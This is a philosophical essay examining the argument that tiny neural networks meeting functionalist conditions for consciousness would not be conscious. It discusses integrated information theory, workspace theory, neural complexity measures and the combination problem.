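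The calculator example is weaker than it looks. Few people who link consciousness to cognition have arithmetic in mind, and a calculator can't use its answer for anything else. Herzog and colleagues add that a universal computer, which can run any program, could find the root in a few lines of code. But a computer running only that program is as narrow as the calculator. Michel and Lau, for instance, require a general system for forming beliefs, which neither machine has. A calculator also isn't a small network, since even a basic one has thousands of transistors. The example shows that some cognition doesn't require consciousness, but not that a few neurons are capable of much cognition.

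Experiments on people provide better evidence. Herzog and colleagues cite several in which attention or cognition seems to occur without consciousness. In one, by Simon van Gaal and others, a masked signal to stop could lead people to hold back a response. Doerig and colleagues describe another, in which people report an arrow's direction faster if an earlier arrow, which they did not consciously see, pointed the same way. Expert chess players can apparently even analyse positions unconsciously.

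These results suggest that processing of this kind isn't enough to make a stimulus conscious, even in a human brain, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion about whether calculators are conscious. But the participants were awake and conscious of other things throughout, and each experiment tested only one or two abilities. A theorist can still hold that a system that combines all of these abilities would be conscious.

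### Size

A theory could also require a large number of neurons, as Taylor did for full consciousness. Herzog and colleagues reply with a chain of 10¹⁰ neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours. They see no obvious reason why this chain would be more capable of consciousness than a chain of three.

A long chain can do far more than a short one. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that works on a line of squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, writes a new one and moves one square left or right, following a fixed table of rules. Suppose each neuron in the chain acts as one square. It needs enough activity states to record the symbol on that square and, when the machine is there, the machine's internal state. Each step then involves only one neuron and a neighbour. A chain of 10¹⁰ such neurons could run any program that needs no more than 10¹⁰ squares,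 while a chain of three could run almost nothing.

Doerig and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying what the neurons do. They write that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the network behaves just like a single neuron. Such a network is large but can do no more than one neuron, which is enough to show that a large number of neurons doesn't guarantee consciousness.

The chain and the uniform network don't show that size is irrelevant, because size could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. A theorist might require a global workspace with at least a million units, and neither example counts against that requirement, because neither has a workspace.

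Evidence from the brain also counts against the idea that size alone makes a system conscious. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but its activity doesn't seem to be part of anyone's experience. And a person has the same number of neurons in dreamless sleep as when awake, so the number can't explain the difference in consciousness. Consciousness might still require a minimum size, because comparisons like these can't reveal a requirement that every human brain meets.

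### The nine-neuron network

Herzog and colleagues agree that complexity is important, because networks with the same number of neurons can behave in trivial or complicated ways depending on their connections. As few as three model neurons can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. They ask which degree of complexity is sufficient for consciousness, how to measure it, and why that degree is enough.

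Herzog and colleagues target a 1998 article by Tononi and Gerald Edelman, *Consciousness and complexity*. According to a later review with the same title, Tononi and Edelman began from the observations that each experience is unified and that it differs from a huge number of others the person could have had. They inferred that the brain process behind an experience must combine integration with differentiation. In Herzog and colleagues' summary, this requires a *functional cluster*, a group of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest of the network and has many different internal states.

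In a footnote, Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons that are supposed to qualify. The neurons form three clusters of three, with only weak connections between clusters. Each neuron has 2ᵖ possible activity states, such as different firing rates, so p bits describe its state. The neurons in a cluster then all take the majority value for each bit in turn. If they start at 101, 100 and 011, for example, the majority values are 1, then 0, then 1, so all three end at 101.

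The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The total is

100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2ᵖ = 200 · (1 − 2⁻ᵖ) milliseconds

which is always less than 200, however large p is. Real neurons couldn't keep this up. The eighth vote would take 0.8 milliseconds, which is less than the time a neuron usually needs to fire once. Herzog and colleagues offer it only as a formal model, though, and the schedule turns out not to matter much.

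To find out whether the network really scores highly, we need the measures themselves. They use *entropy*, written H, which for equally likely states is the number of bits needed to specify the state. Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Clustering*, define the *integration* of a system X with parts x₁, x₂ and so on as

I(X) = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … − H(X)

This is zero if the parts vary independently. They also use *mutual information*, the number of bits that two groups of neurons share:

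MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A and B together)

*A measure for brain complexity* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1994) introduced *neural complexity*. To calculate it, one splits the system in two in every possible way, averages the mutual information between the two parts over the splits of each size, and adds up the averages. Three neurons can only be split into one and two, so their neural complexity is the average number of bits that one neuron shares with the other two.

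Suppose that every bit starts as an independent coin toss. The values for one cluster, in bits, are then:

| | Before the votes | After the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each neuron | p | p |
| Entropy of the cluster | 3p | p |
| Integration | 0 | 3p − p = 2p |
| Neural complexity | 0 | p + p − p = p |

Herzog and colleagues are therefore right that both values can be as high as anyone likes, since nothing limits p. The starting bits must be random, because all of these values would be zero if the neurons started in the same states every time.

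The weak connections between clusters raise another measure, the *cluster index*, which is a group's integration divided by the information it shares with everything outside it. With p = 10, a cluster has an integration of 20 bits. If it shares 0.1 bits with the other six neurons, the ratio is 200. If weaker connections reduce the shared information to 0.01 bits, the ratio is 2,000, although nothing inside the cluster has changed. By this measure, each set of three neurons is a cluster and the other six are only its surroundings. Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues also adjust the index for the size of the group. In one of their simulations, six of eleven elements formed a cluster with an index of 47.

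### Does the network have the right kind of complexity?

A defender of Tononi and Edelman can object that their measure wasn't meant for three neurons in identical states. According to *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, neural complexity should be low when the parts are all independent or all synchronised, and highest in between. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) mentions perfectly correlated units as a problem case for the measure. The neurons in each cluster end up perfectly correlated, yet their complexity is p.

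This follows from the mathematics of very small systems. Buzzi and Zambotti (2009), in *A probabilistic study of neural complexity*, use a slightly different scale, on which the cluster's complexity is p/2. They calculate that this is the maximum for three units with 2ᵖ states each. A quite different system also reaches the maximum: two on–off units vary independently, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of these units are independent, but all three together are not, which is the combination of differentiation and integration that Tononi and Edelman wanted. Three on–off units that copy one another get the same score. In large systems, copying no longer reaches the maximum, because the maximum grows in proportion to the number of units, while the score of a fully synchronised system levels off.

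The nine-neuron network meets the condition as the formula states it, but arguably not as its inventors intended. They could reply by restricting the measure to larger systems. They would need a reason for the restriction, and they have a fairly good one, because with three units the formula can't distinguish copying from the intended pattern.

A second objection is that the complexity has moved inside the units. A neuron with 1,024 states that can vote on its bits one at a time is a small computer. We can expose this complexity by replacing each ten-bit neuron with ten on–off units, one for each bit. Each unit turns on if at least two of the three units for that bit in its cluster, including itself, are on. The network now has 90 units, and they agree on all ten bits in a single step, without the shrinking time intervals.

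Ninety units is still tiny compared with a brain, so in terms of size the objection does little to weaken Herzog and colleagues' argument. But the larger version has a flaw that the original concealed, which is that the units for one bit never affect the units for another. Each cluster of 30 is ten separate sets of three, and each set votes on one bit by itself. The ten bits seemed to belong together only because Herzog and colleagues had described them as the state of one neuron. They could connect the sets, but the bits would then depend on one another. That would reduce the variety of states, so the scores would have to be recalculated.

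Doerig and colleagues rely on the 2007 article to claim that networks of fewer than ten neurons can have high complexity by many definitions. By the neural complexity measure, this is true only if each neuron has many states. A cluster of three on–off units, for example, has a p of 1 and a complexity of one bit.

A theorist could therefore exclude small networks by requiring a minimum complexity. Buzzi and Zambotti prove that, on their scale, N units with d states each can't have a complexity above (N/2) · log₂ d. For on–off units that is N/2 bits, so a theory that required 1,000 bits would exclude any network of fewer than 2,000 such units.

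But 1,000 bits wouldn't be enough for consciousness either, because the complexities of independent systems add up, as Buzzi and Zambotti also show. Three on–off units that copy one another have half a bit of complexity on their scale, so 2,000 such trios have 1,000 bits in total, even if each trio sits in its own sealed box. A theorist can exclude the boxes by also requiring a single functional cluster, but she still has to explain why the minimum is 1,000 bits and not 100.

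### What can a few units compute?

The nine-neuron network raises the more general question of what counts as small. Nine on–off units have 2⁹ = 512 joint states. Without noise or outside input, such a network returns to an earlier state within 512 steps and then repeats the same cycle forever. With input, its state can distinguish at most 512 input histories. If each of the nine units has 2¹⁰ states instead, the network has 2⁹⁰ joint states, which is more than 10²⁷.

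In the extreme case, a unit's activity can take any value between 0 and 1 with unlimited precision. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) reports a proof, developed with Eduardo Sontag, that a fixed, finite network of such units can simulate any Turing machine. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

The network can do this without growing, even though a Turing machine can use as many squares as it needs, because one number can store any amount of text if it has enough digits. According to *Universal neural field computation* (2013), the activities of just two units represent essentially all of the squares, and most of the other units represent the machine's control states. In a simplified decimal version, the number 0.101 stores the symbols 1, 0, 1. Dividing by ten and adding 0.1 puts a 1 at the front, which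 gives 0.1101. Multiplying by ten and subtracting 1 removes it, which gives 0.101. One of the two units stores the symbols to the left of the machine's position, and the other stores those to the right. When the machine moves, the network takes a symbol from one number and adds it to the other.

Later designs use fewer units. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with 259 units, compared with 886 in Siegelmann and Sontag's. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) claims that 11 are enough if the connections can multiply signals together and precision is unlimited.

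With unlimited precision, then, 11 units could in principle run any program, including a detailed simulation of a human brain if such a program exists. People might still deny that those units are conscious, but they couldn't defend this by pointing out that there are only 11, because the digits would store an enormous amount of structure.

Noise removes this power. Suppose a disturbance changes 0.1101 by 0.0001. Removing a symbol multiplies both the number and the error by ten. After three removals the error is 0.1, as large as the difference between a 1 and a 0 in the first decimal place, so the network can no longer read the next symbol reliably.

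More generally, if noise can shift a unit's activity by up to 0.0005 in either direction, the network can distinguish only about 1,000 levels, or about ten bits per unit. The two units that represent the squares could then hold at most about 20 bits. Real neurons may carry even less. A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second can fire 0 to 20 times in 200 milliseconds, so its spike count has 21 possible values, or a little over four bits. Exact spike timing could carry more, but not an unlimited amount.

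For the small network argument to work, therefore, the network must have not just few units but also few distinguishable states per unit and simple rules for how the units affect one another. The two neurons that excite each other, the thermostat and the six-unit workspace are all small in this sense when their units have few levels of activity. The nine-neuron network is small only if p is small, and then its complexity is low. Herzog and colleagues can make it as complex as they like by increasing p, but each increase also weakens the reason for being sure that it isn't conscious.

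### When is an added condition principled?

Herzog and colleagues don't see how a computational theory could escape their argument "without appealing to unspecific or even mysterious forces." That is too pessimistic, because a minimum of 1,000 bits is neither unspecific nor mysterious. Its weakness is that nothing in the theory explains why the minimum is 1,000 bits.

The "curve-fitting" charge from Johnjoe McFadden's *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* applies here. The paper supports the charge with Bayesian reasoning, which favours theories that make sharp predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. Someone who had predicted that it always lands heads gave this result a probability of 1, while someone who had considered every possible bias equally likely gave it 1/6. The result therefore favours the first prediction by six to one. A theory with an adjustable threshold is like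 the second prediction, because it could have accommodated many other results.

Nobody has observed whether a tiny network is conscious. A theorist who sets a threshold just high enough to exclude tiny networks is therefore fitting her theory to a shared judgement about them, so its agreement with that judgement doesn't support the theory. To avoid this problem, she needs a reason for the threshold that she could have given even if nobody had thought of the small network argument.

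McFadden tries to derive a size threshold from a physical mechanism. In his theory, consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field, and information in the field is "reportably conscious" only if it affects the neurons that control movement. A field seems to need a gradient of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre to influence firing. Thousands or millions of aligned neurons have to fire together to produce that gradient, so a small network's field is usually too weak. This threshold is based on measurements, not on intuitions about small networks.

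McFadden's exclusion of small networks depends heavily on the word "reportably". He admits that a rival field theory without this requirement gives him no reason to exclude them. On such a theory, a weak field might involve an experience that never affects behaviour. The figure of thousands of neurons also depends on how strong a field each neuron produces. An engineer could presumably build a few electronic units with much stronger fields, and McFadden would need a different reason to exclude those. His requirement that the system also generate thoughts provides one, but applying it requires an account of what a thought is.

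Evidence from people can also support a complexity requirement. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes the *perturbational complexity index*, which researchers calculate by sending a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex and recording the brain's electrical response across the scalp. The index distinguishes conscious states, including dreams during sleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine, from unconscious ones. This gives theorists a reason to care about complexity that is independent of tiny networks. No comparable evidence exists for size. But a threshold on this index separates states of a human brain, and nobody knows how to convert it into a minimum for nine neurons, which have no cortex to stimulate or scalp to record from.

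A workspace theorist might instead appeal to the purpose of a workspace. Suppose that purpose is to let modules share information without a separate connection between every pair. Connecting n modules directly in both directions takes n(n − 1) links, while a central workspace takes only 2n. With 100 modules, a workspace reduces the number of links from 9,900 to 200. With two modules, it increases the number from two to four, and with three it makes no difference. This is a principled reason to exclude the six-unit network if its two inputs are its only modules. But a workspace already saves links with four modules, and a network with four simple modules could still have fewer than 20 units.

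## Could such small networks be conscious?

A theorist who finds no good reason to exclude tiny networks can accept that they are conscious and reject the argument's third claim, that N is not conscious. Herzog and colleagues give no evidence for that claim but expect readers to accept it.

### What supports the intuition?

Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that people usually grant consciousness to others who can say what they feel, or who look and behave more or less like themselves. People are less confident about infants and patients with severe brain injuries, who can't describe their experiences. A network of six units has none of these usual signs of consciousness, but their absence isn't evidence that the network lacks it.

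Experiments can't settle the question, because researchers would have no way to tell whether the network was having an experience. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) describes the general problem as the lack of an independent "consciousness-meter" for checking a theory's predictions.

The best indirect evidence that such small networks aren't conscious comes from unconscious processing in people. Tononi points out that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though it contains so many neurons. If so much activity can take place without experience, it seems unlikely that six units produce experience. But Aaronson notes that this evidence only concerns the person's own consciousness. The cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that the person doesn't know about. Aaronson doesn't claim that it does, and few people would.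 But people reject the idea because it seems implausible, which is also why they deny that six units are conscious.

There are reasons to distrust this intuition. Larissa Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, suggests in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that we associate consciousness with intelligence because the two seem to go together in animals. The intuition about six units may therefore reflect only their lack of intelligence, which nobody disputes. Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, imagined people who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle. They would probably conclude that a frying pan can't be hot, because it has no wire or switch. We are in a similar position, since each of us directly observes only our own consciousness. These people would be wrong about a pan heating on the stove, but the same reasoning would lead them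 to conclude correctly that the plates in the cupboard aren't hot. The analogy is therefore a reason to be less sure that small networks lack experience, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

The better supported a theory is, the surer we must be that a small network isn't conscious before rejecting the theory on that basis. Suppose a theory says that any system meeting condition C is conscious, and a small network N meets C. The theory then can't be more probable than the claim that N is conscious. Someone who is 90% sure that N isn't conscious can be at most 10% confident in the theory, and someone who is 40% confident in the theory can be at most 60% sure that N isn't conscious. Strong evidence for the theory could therefore override the intuition that N isn't conscious. But the evidence that C is sufficient in every system, and not just in healthy adults, is weak, so even a moderately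 strong intuition may outweigh it.

### Lamme and integrated information theory

Herzog and colleagues report that Lamme accepts some kind of "almost vanishing" consciousness in small networks. This is consistent with his theory. If recurrence separates conscious from unconscious vision, and nothing else in the brain is needed, then two units that excite each other meet the requirement for consciousness.

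It is less clear what "almost vanishing" means. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises a similar question about the amounts of consciousness in integrated information theory. A larger amount could mean more experiences or more intense ones, but the contributor is sure that the theory's proponents mean neither. A small amount also doesn't remove the original question. As Albantakis puts it, either it feels like something to be a system or it doesn't, so a network with a very faint experience is still conscious.

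Integrated information theory gives a specific reason to attribute consciousness to a system of two units. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information that a whole system specifies beyond what its parts specify separately. The full calculation is complicated, and Tononi has revised it more than once, but a simplified version shows why two units are enough.

In the recurrent pair, units A and B each copy the other's last state. If the four possible previous states were equally likely, the pair's present state identifies which one occurred, which is 2 bits of information. Cutting the signal from A to B by replacing it with random noise leaves only 1 bit, because B's state no longer carries information about A's past. Cutting the signal from B to A also loses 1 bit. If Φ is the loss from the least damaging cut, the pair has a Φ of 1.

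In a feedforward pair, A affects B but B doesn't affect A. Cutting B's influence on A therefore changes nothing, so Φ is 0. Doerig and colleagues report that proponents of the theory accept that two recurrently connected neurons are conscious.

The theory doesn't imply that everything is conscious. In *Consciousness*, a 2014 version of their article, Tononi and Koch say that heaps of sand, groups of people and feedforward networks aren't conscious. Although the theory attributes some experience to a pair of units, they also think that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing while behaving exactly like a person.

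Tononi argues for this from the axioms of integrated information theory. Every experience is unified and specific, for example, so whatever produces it must have matching causal properties. But even if every experience is integrated, some integrated systems might not have experiences. Grossberg's claim about resonance has the same problem, since some resonant systems might not be conscious. Integrated information theory addresses the problem by proposing that experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure. The proposal might be right, but the axioms don't prove it, and the evidence for it comes from human brains.

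### A functional theory that accepts small networks

*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (Aksyuk, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a functionalist theory that links consciousness to a way of learning. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input, and when several features that it failed to predict occur together for long enough, it treats them as effects of a single new cause. For example, someone who sees and hears a loud red car on the left binds the colour, sound, shape and location together. Being asked the car's colour can then bring back the red, because each feature now helps to predict the others. Aksyuk argues that this makes the bound features globally available, as workspace theory requires.

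A few units could do the binding. Suppose a network has two feature units and one spare unit, and the features bind if each one's prediction error, multiplied by its duration in seconds, exceeds 0.2. If both errors are 0.9 and last for 0.3 seconds, each product is 0.27, and the spare unit forms connections to both features. If a mask cuts the errors off after 0.1 seconds, each product is only 0.09, and the features don't bind.

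But besides binding, Aksyuk requires the system to estimate future rewards, learn which actions lead to them, and have sensors, actuators and a world to act in. The six-unit and ten-unit networks don't qualify, because they never learn. On Aksyuk's account, though, any network with the full organisation is conscious, whatever its size, even if its consciousness is "simple and limited in what it can represent, learn or enact." Nobody yet knows how small such a network could be, since Aksyuk describes the design only qualitatively.

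Aksyuk's theory mainly explains access consciousness, and treats phenomenal consciousness as something a system perceives about itself. A sophisticated system can bind "the sensory experience of" to "the red car" just as it binds "red" to "car", and so represent itself as having an experience. A simple system might bind features and make the result globally available without representing itself in this way. Many people would accept that a small network could be conscious in that limited sense, but would still want to know whether there is something it is like to be the network. Aksyuk's theory doesn't settle that question for someone who thinks that having an experience is more than representing oneself as having one.

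### Does this change what "consciousness" means?

The fullest debate about accepting such results took place on Aaronson's blog in 2014. Max Tegmark challenged Aaronson to support his doubts with a calculation, which he set out to do in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. In his later post, he explains that a square grid of *n* simple logic gates has a Φ of about √*n*, so a grid of 10,000 gates would have a Φ of about 100. A single line of gates would have a tiny Φ however long it was. Under integrated information theory, a large enough grid could therefore be more conscious than a person while doing nothing intelligent.

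Tononi replied that common sense is a poor guide. People once found it obvious that the Sun orbits the Earth. He wanted to test theories against established facts, such as the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep and the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum.

Aaronson answered with an analogy to temperature. Suppose someone redefines temperature, and a thermometer based on the new definition gives boiling water a lower reading than ice. We wouldn't call this a discovery, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Aaronson thinks we likewise learn what "consciousness" means from clear cases, such as people who are awake, who are conscious, and rocks, walls and Microsoft Word, which are not. A definition may surprise us about fish or coma patients, but if it gets the clear cases wrong, it must define something else. He suggested using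 two terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness".

(Doerig and colleagues borrowed the term "paradigm case" from Aaronson but use it more narrowly. A rock is a paradigm case in his sense but not in theirs.)

In *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Jon Mallatt adds a practical worry that changing the meaning of "consciousness", a core term in many fields of neuroscience, would force researchers to redefine many related terms as well.

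The analogy with temperature works only if examples of unconscious things are part of the meaning of "consciousness", and they may not be. Block explained phenomenal consciousness by pointing to experiences such as seeing and being in pain. A person can understand the word from those examples and still wonder whether a wall has experiences. If she decides that it does, she is probably wrong about walls, but she is still using the word correctly. Another reader of the blog made a similar point in Tononi's defence, that when Tononi says there is something it is like to be the grid, he is making a surprising claim about the ordinary kind of consciousness.

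Aaronson has a better argument, which is that Tononi can't count the cerebellum's low Φ in the theory's favour and ignore the grid's high Φ. We can't be sure that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own unless we trust our judgement about such things, and Tononi tells us not to trust that judgement about the grid.

A third reader replied that the theory predicts which parts of the brain contribute to the consciousness a person reports, and that the cerebellum is a fair test of this prediction whether or not it has a separate consciousness of its own. That seems right, but the test mainly supports the theory as an account of where a person's consciousness is located. It gives much less support to the theory's claims about grids.

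One of the readers asked whether Tononi would rather see someone destroy a grid or a living human cerebellum. Another replied that, on Tononi's theory, the grid would experience only empty two-dimensional space and couldn't suffer. If so, we could accept that the grid is conscious without treating it differently. But its consciousness wouldn't affect its behavior either, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it.

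### Small systems as tests of a theory

Albantakis thinks very small systems are useful even though nobody can check whether they are conscious. In physics, the Ising model represents a magnet as a lattice of particles that are each either up or down and interact only with their neighbours. It is far simpler than a real magnet, yet it explains how a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Small models can similarly help consciousness research by making theorists state exactly what their terms mean. To build a global workspace, for example, a theorist must decide what counts as a module and as broadcast.

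Proponents of integrated information theory typically use networks of three to six on–off units. Exact results are hard to get for larger networks because the number of states, subsystems and ways of dividing a network grows exponentially with its size. Results from small networks can still suggest experiments on people. For example, in a small network, changing a connection can change the causal structure even when the activity of the units stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that a similar change in a person's brain could alter her experience without altering her brain activity, and researchers can ask her whether her experience changed.

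Workspace theorists have mostly used small models differently. Albantakis notes that Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their model was not "an exhaustive description of a 'conscious workspace'". An exception is the Conscious Turing Machine, which Blum and Blum proposed in 2021. It is a deliberately simple workspace meant to show the minimum that experience requires. It relies on an inner language called Brainish, which they have yet to work out in detail.

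Albantakis also argues that any principled theory implies a simplest conscious system, and that the theory's proponents must accept this system, however strange it seems, rather than add a requirement just to exclude it. This is reasonable, but the simplest conscious system need not be small. If a theory requires flexible reasoning, the simplest system might have millions of units. A principled theorist therefore need not accept that a pair of neurons is conscious unless the pair meets her theory's condition.

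Mallatt notes that articles on integrated information theory tend to discuss either very simple systems or the human cortex. He suggests studying systems of intermediate size, such as the brains of the roundworm *C. elegans* and larval zebrafish. These animals can't report experiences either, but they can learn, so researchers have more behaviour to compare with a theory's predictions.

### Where is the cut-off?

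A theorist who accepts that some small networks are conscious still has to say which ones, without any data on small networks. Even the natural-seeming rule that a system is conscious when its Φ is above zero depends on how one defines Φ. Doerig and colleagues cite work showing that other measures also fit the axioms of integrated information theory and can give very different results.

A small change to the simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we cut the connections in both directions at once instead of one direction at a time. In the feedforward pair, B's present state reveals A's previous state, which is 1 bit of information. The new cut removes that bit, so the pair scores 1 instead of 0. Both calculations measure what the whole specifies beyond its parts, but only the second implies that the feedforward pair is conscious. A theorist can give reasons for preferring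 the first, such as a belief that experience requires parts that affect each other, but she can't examine the pair to find out whether she is right.

### Joining two networks

Herzog and colleagues raise the further problem of how many consciousnesses would exist if two separate three-neuron networks, each with its own consciousness, were connected. There might be one unified consciousness. There might still be two, as some researchers have proposed for split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Or new groups of neurons, drawn from both networks, might have small consciousnesses of their own. If every recurrent connection or winner-take-all competition is enough for consciousness, there could be as many consciousnesses as there are connections or competitions.

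According to integrated information theory, when conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose that each network of three has a Φ of 1, and that the link between them is so weak that cutting it would lose only 0.1 bits. The combined network then has a Φ of at most 0.1, because Φ depends on the least damaging cut, so only the two small networks remain conscious. Mallatt uses the same rule to explain why the theory rejects group minds. People in a group interact much less than the parts of each person's brain do, so the individual minds have a higher Φ than the group.

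Now suppose that an engineer strengthens the link until the least damaging cut to the combined network would lose 1.2 bits, while each half still has a Φ of 1. The combined network is then conscious and the halves aren't. One consciousness replaced two when the combined network's Φ rose from just below 1 to just above 1. The units might behave almost identically before and after, so no observer could tell that this had happened.

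Aksyuk instead holds that each complete instance of the required organisation is separately conscious, even inside a larger network. Aksyuk speculates that a split-brain patient has two largely separate instances, and holds that the halves of a normal brain are too closely connected to count as two. This is plausible for these cases, but Aksyuk doesn't say how much connection turns two instances into one. Overlapping instances are also a problem. A brain that lost a single neuron would presumably keep the required organisation, so an intact brain seems to contain a slightly different instance for every neuron it could lose. Aksyuk says that a normal brain has only one instance, but gives no rule for choosing among them.

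### The large network argument

The *large network argument* raises the same problem for a whole brain. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems.

If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, even a small network can contain many conscious groups of units. In a network of ten units that all connect to one another in both directions, every group of two or more units would be conscious. There would be 2¹⁰ − 11 = 1,013 such groups, and more than a million in a network of 20 units.

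Doerig and colleagues think the theorist must either explain which subsystem is conscious or deny that consciousness is unified. They cite some evidence for the second option from Moutoussis and Zeki, who found that people perceive a stimulus's colour and motion at slightly different times, and who argued that the brain may hold several consciousnesses at once. But this evidence suggests only two or three separate streams of visual experience, and the theorist would have to accept billions.

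One of the two problems in the argument is what philosophers call the *combination problem*, which is how a person's single consciousness could be made up of many small ones. It is serious for a theorist who thinks that large minds are made of small ones, but a workspace theorist does not have to think this. She can say that the whole brain is conscious because it has a global workspace, and that any small workspaces inside it do not contribute to its consciousness.

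The extra minds are still a problem. A person's feeling of having a single consciousness doesn't rule them out, since she would have no access to their experiences, just as she would have none to those of a conscious cerebellum. So the theorist could accept that they exist. But the theorist would then have to believe that every human head contains billions of subjects nobody can detect, and most people would take that as a reason to look for another theory.

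Integrated information theory avoids this result, because the rule about the highest Φ excludes most of the overlapping groups. Doerig and colleagues object that the rule excludes too much. They argue that a system's Φ is always at least as high as the Φ of any of its subsystems. The stars and planets in a galaxy affect one another through gravity, so their Φ is above zero, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that only the universe as a whole would be conscious. Their premise about subsystems seems to be mistaken. In the example above, the combined network had a Φ of at most 0.1, while each half had a Φ of 1. Aaronson, a critic of the theory, also notes that a system of two giant components with only a weak connection between them would have a small Φ.

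A better criticism is that the rule doesn't follow from the axiom behind it. According to that axiom, every experience has a definite content. A person looking at a red cup, for example, has an experience with particular limits. But those limits apply only to her experience, and an overlapping group of neurons could have another experience with its own limits. The rule also requires comparing so many groups of neurons that it is impossible to apply exactly to a brain. The theory therefore gives a definite answer in principle, but nobody can calculate it for brains, the systems whose consciousness we know most about.

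### Can workspace theory count its workspaces?

Albantakis argues that workspace theory has no principle for choosing between nested or overlapping workspaces. A workspace theorist could appeal to the requirement that a workspace be global. A small circuit in the visual cortex may broadcast to its neighbours, but it doesn't broadcast to most of the brain's modules, so it isn't a global workspace in that brain. This would exclude most of the extra minds without any calculation.

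However, it has the strange consequence that the circuit could become conscious merely because a surgeon cut it off from everything else. If the surgeon removed the circuit and kept it alive in a dish, its neighbours would be the only modules left, so its broadcast would be global. Integrated information theory faces a similar consequence, since a group of neurons can have the highest Φ once the larger system around it is gone.

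The theorist also needs to know where one system ends and another begins. Joining two copies of the six-unit workspace, X and Y, shows why this is difficult. Each workspace unit receives an extra signal of strength *k* when the unit for the same content in the other copy is on, and loses *k* when the unit for the rival content there is on. The feedback is off and there is no outside input.

| Link strength *k* | X holds a content, Y is empty | X and Y hold different contents |
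|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Y stays empty | Both keep their contents |
| 1 | The content spreads to Y | Both keep their contents |
| 2 | The content spreads to Y | Both lose their contents |

With a link of 0.1, X and Y behave like two workspaces. With a link of 2, they behave much like one. If they hold different contents, both lose them, and the next content to ignite in one copy spreads to the other. With a link of 1, X and Y behave like one workspace when Y is empty, because a content that ignites in X spreads to Y, but like two when each already holds a different content, because both contents remain.

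A workspace theorist could choose a stricter or looser test for when two workspaces count as one, but the theory doesn't determine which test is right. She could also accept that the question sometimes has no definite answer, just as there may be no definite answer to whether two touching clouds are one cloud. Workspaces are defined by what they do, so this is a natural view of them. But applied to experiences, it would mean that there is sometimes no fact about whether one subject or two is having them, which is much harder to accept.

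## Does the argument count against functionalism itself?

People who can't accept that a network of six units is conscious will conclude that any theory with this implication is missing something. Functionalism could still be true, because the missing part might be another functional condition. The small network argument would count against functionalism itself only if no functional condition could supply what is missing.

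### A weak and a strong conclusion

Herzog and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion at the end of their article than in the abstract. They write in the abstract that "current models are incomplete", but in the closing sentence they say they don't see how computational approaches can escape the argument without appealing to "unspecific or even mysterious forces". The later conclusion covers computational approaches in general, including theories that nobody has thought of yet.

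The weak conclusion follows from the examples, provided that the networks meet the conditions and are not conscious. The strong conclusion needs a further premise: for any functional condition that anyone could propose, some small, unconscious network meets it. Herzog and colleagues don't argue for this premise. Their cases would support it only if they were typical of those that haven't been tried. They may not be typical, because most are simple mechanisms that researchers could look for in a brain or build into a model.

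The premise is also false as it stands. One functional condition is that a system can store any sequence of 100 on–off signals and then repeat it. This condition is functional because it doesn't mention what the system is made of. No tiny network of on–off units can meet it, since it requires a different state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and nine units have only 512 states. Meeting it isn't sufficient for consciousness, because a cheap sound recorder can do so. The complete functional organisation of a human brain, which no small network has, is a more important example because a functionalist about experience must hold that anything with that organisation is conscious.

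The closing sentence may be weaker than it looks. It begins "at the current state" and describes what the three could see in 2007, without proving that nothing else is possible. Read this way, it is a challenge to theorists to name the missing part.

The argument does not favour functionalism's rivals either. If biological tissue alone were sufficient for consciousness, three living neurons in a dish would be conscious. A defender of a biological theory could reply that only tissue with a certain organisation is conscious, but would then have to describe that organisation, and a critic could look for a small piece of tissue that has it.

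### What might be missing?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sympathise with the objection, but they don't want people to use it simply to end discussion of whether machines could be conscious. They think anyone who proposes a missing condition has to show that it is intuitively plausible and sufficiently supported by the science of consciousness. They consider four candidates: the capacity to represent, the capacity to think, agency, and having a point of view.

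They doubt that a small model could think, be an agent or have a point of view in the relevant sense. They don't say the same about representation, which is the easiest requirement for a small network to meet, at least if responding reliably to flames is enough to represent them. A theorist could make it harder to meet by saying that a state represents flames only if evolution or learning gave it that function. A network that an engineer wired by hand would then represent nothing.

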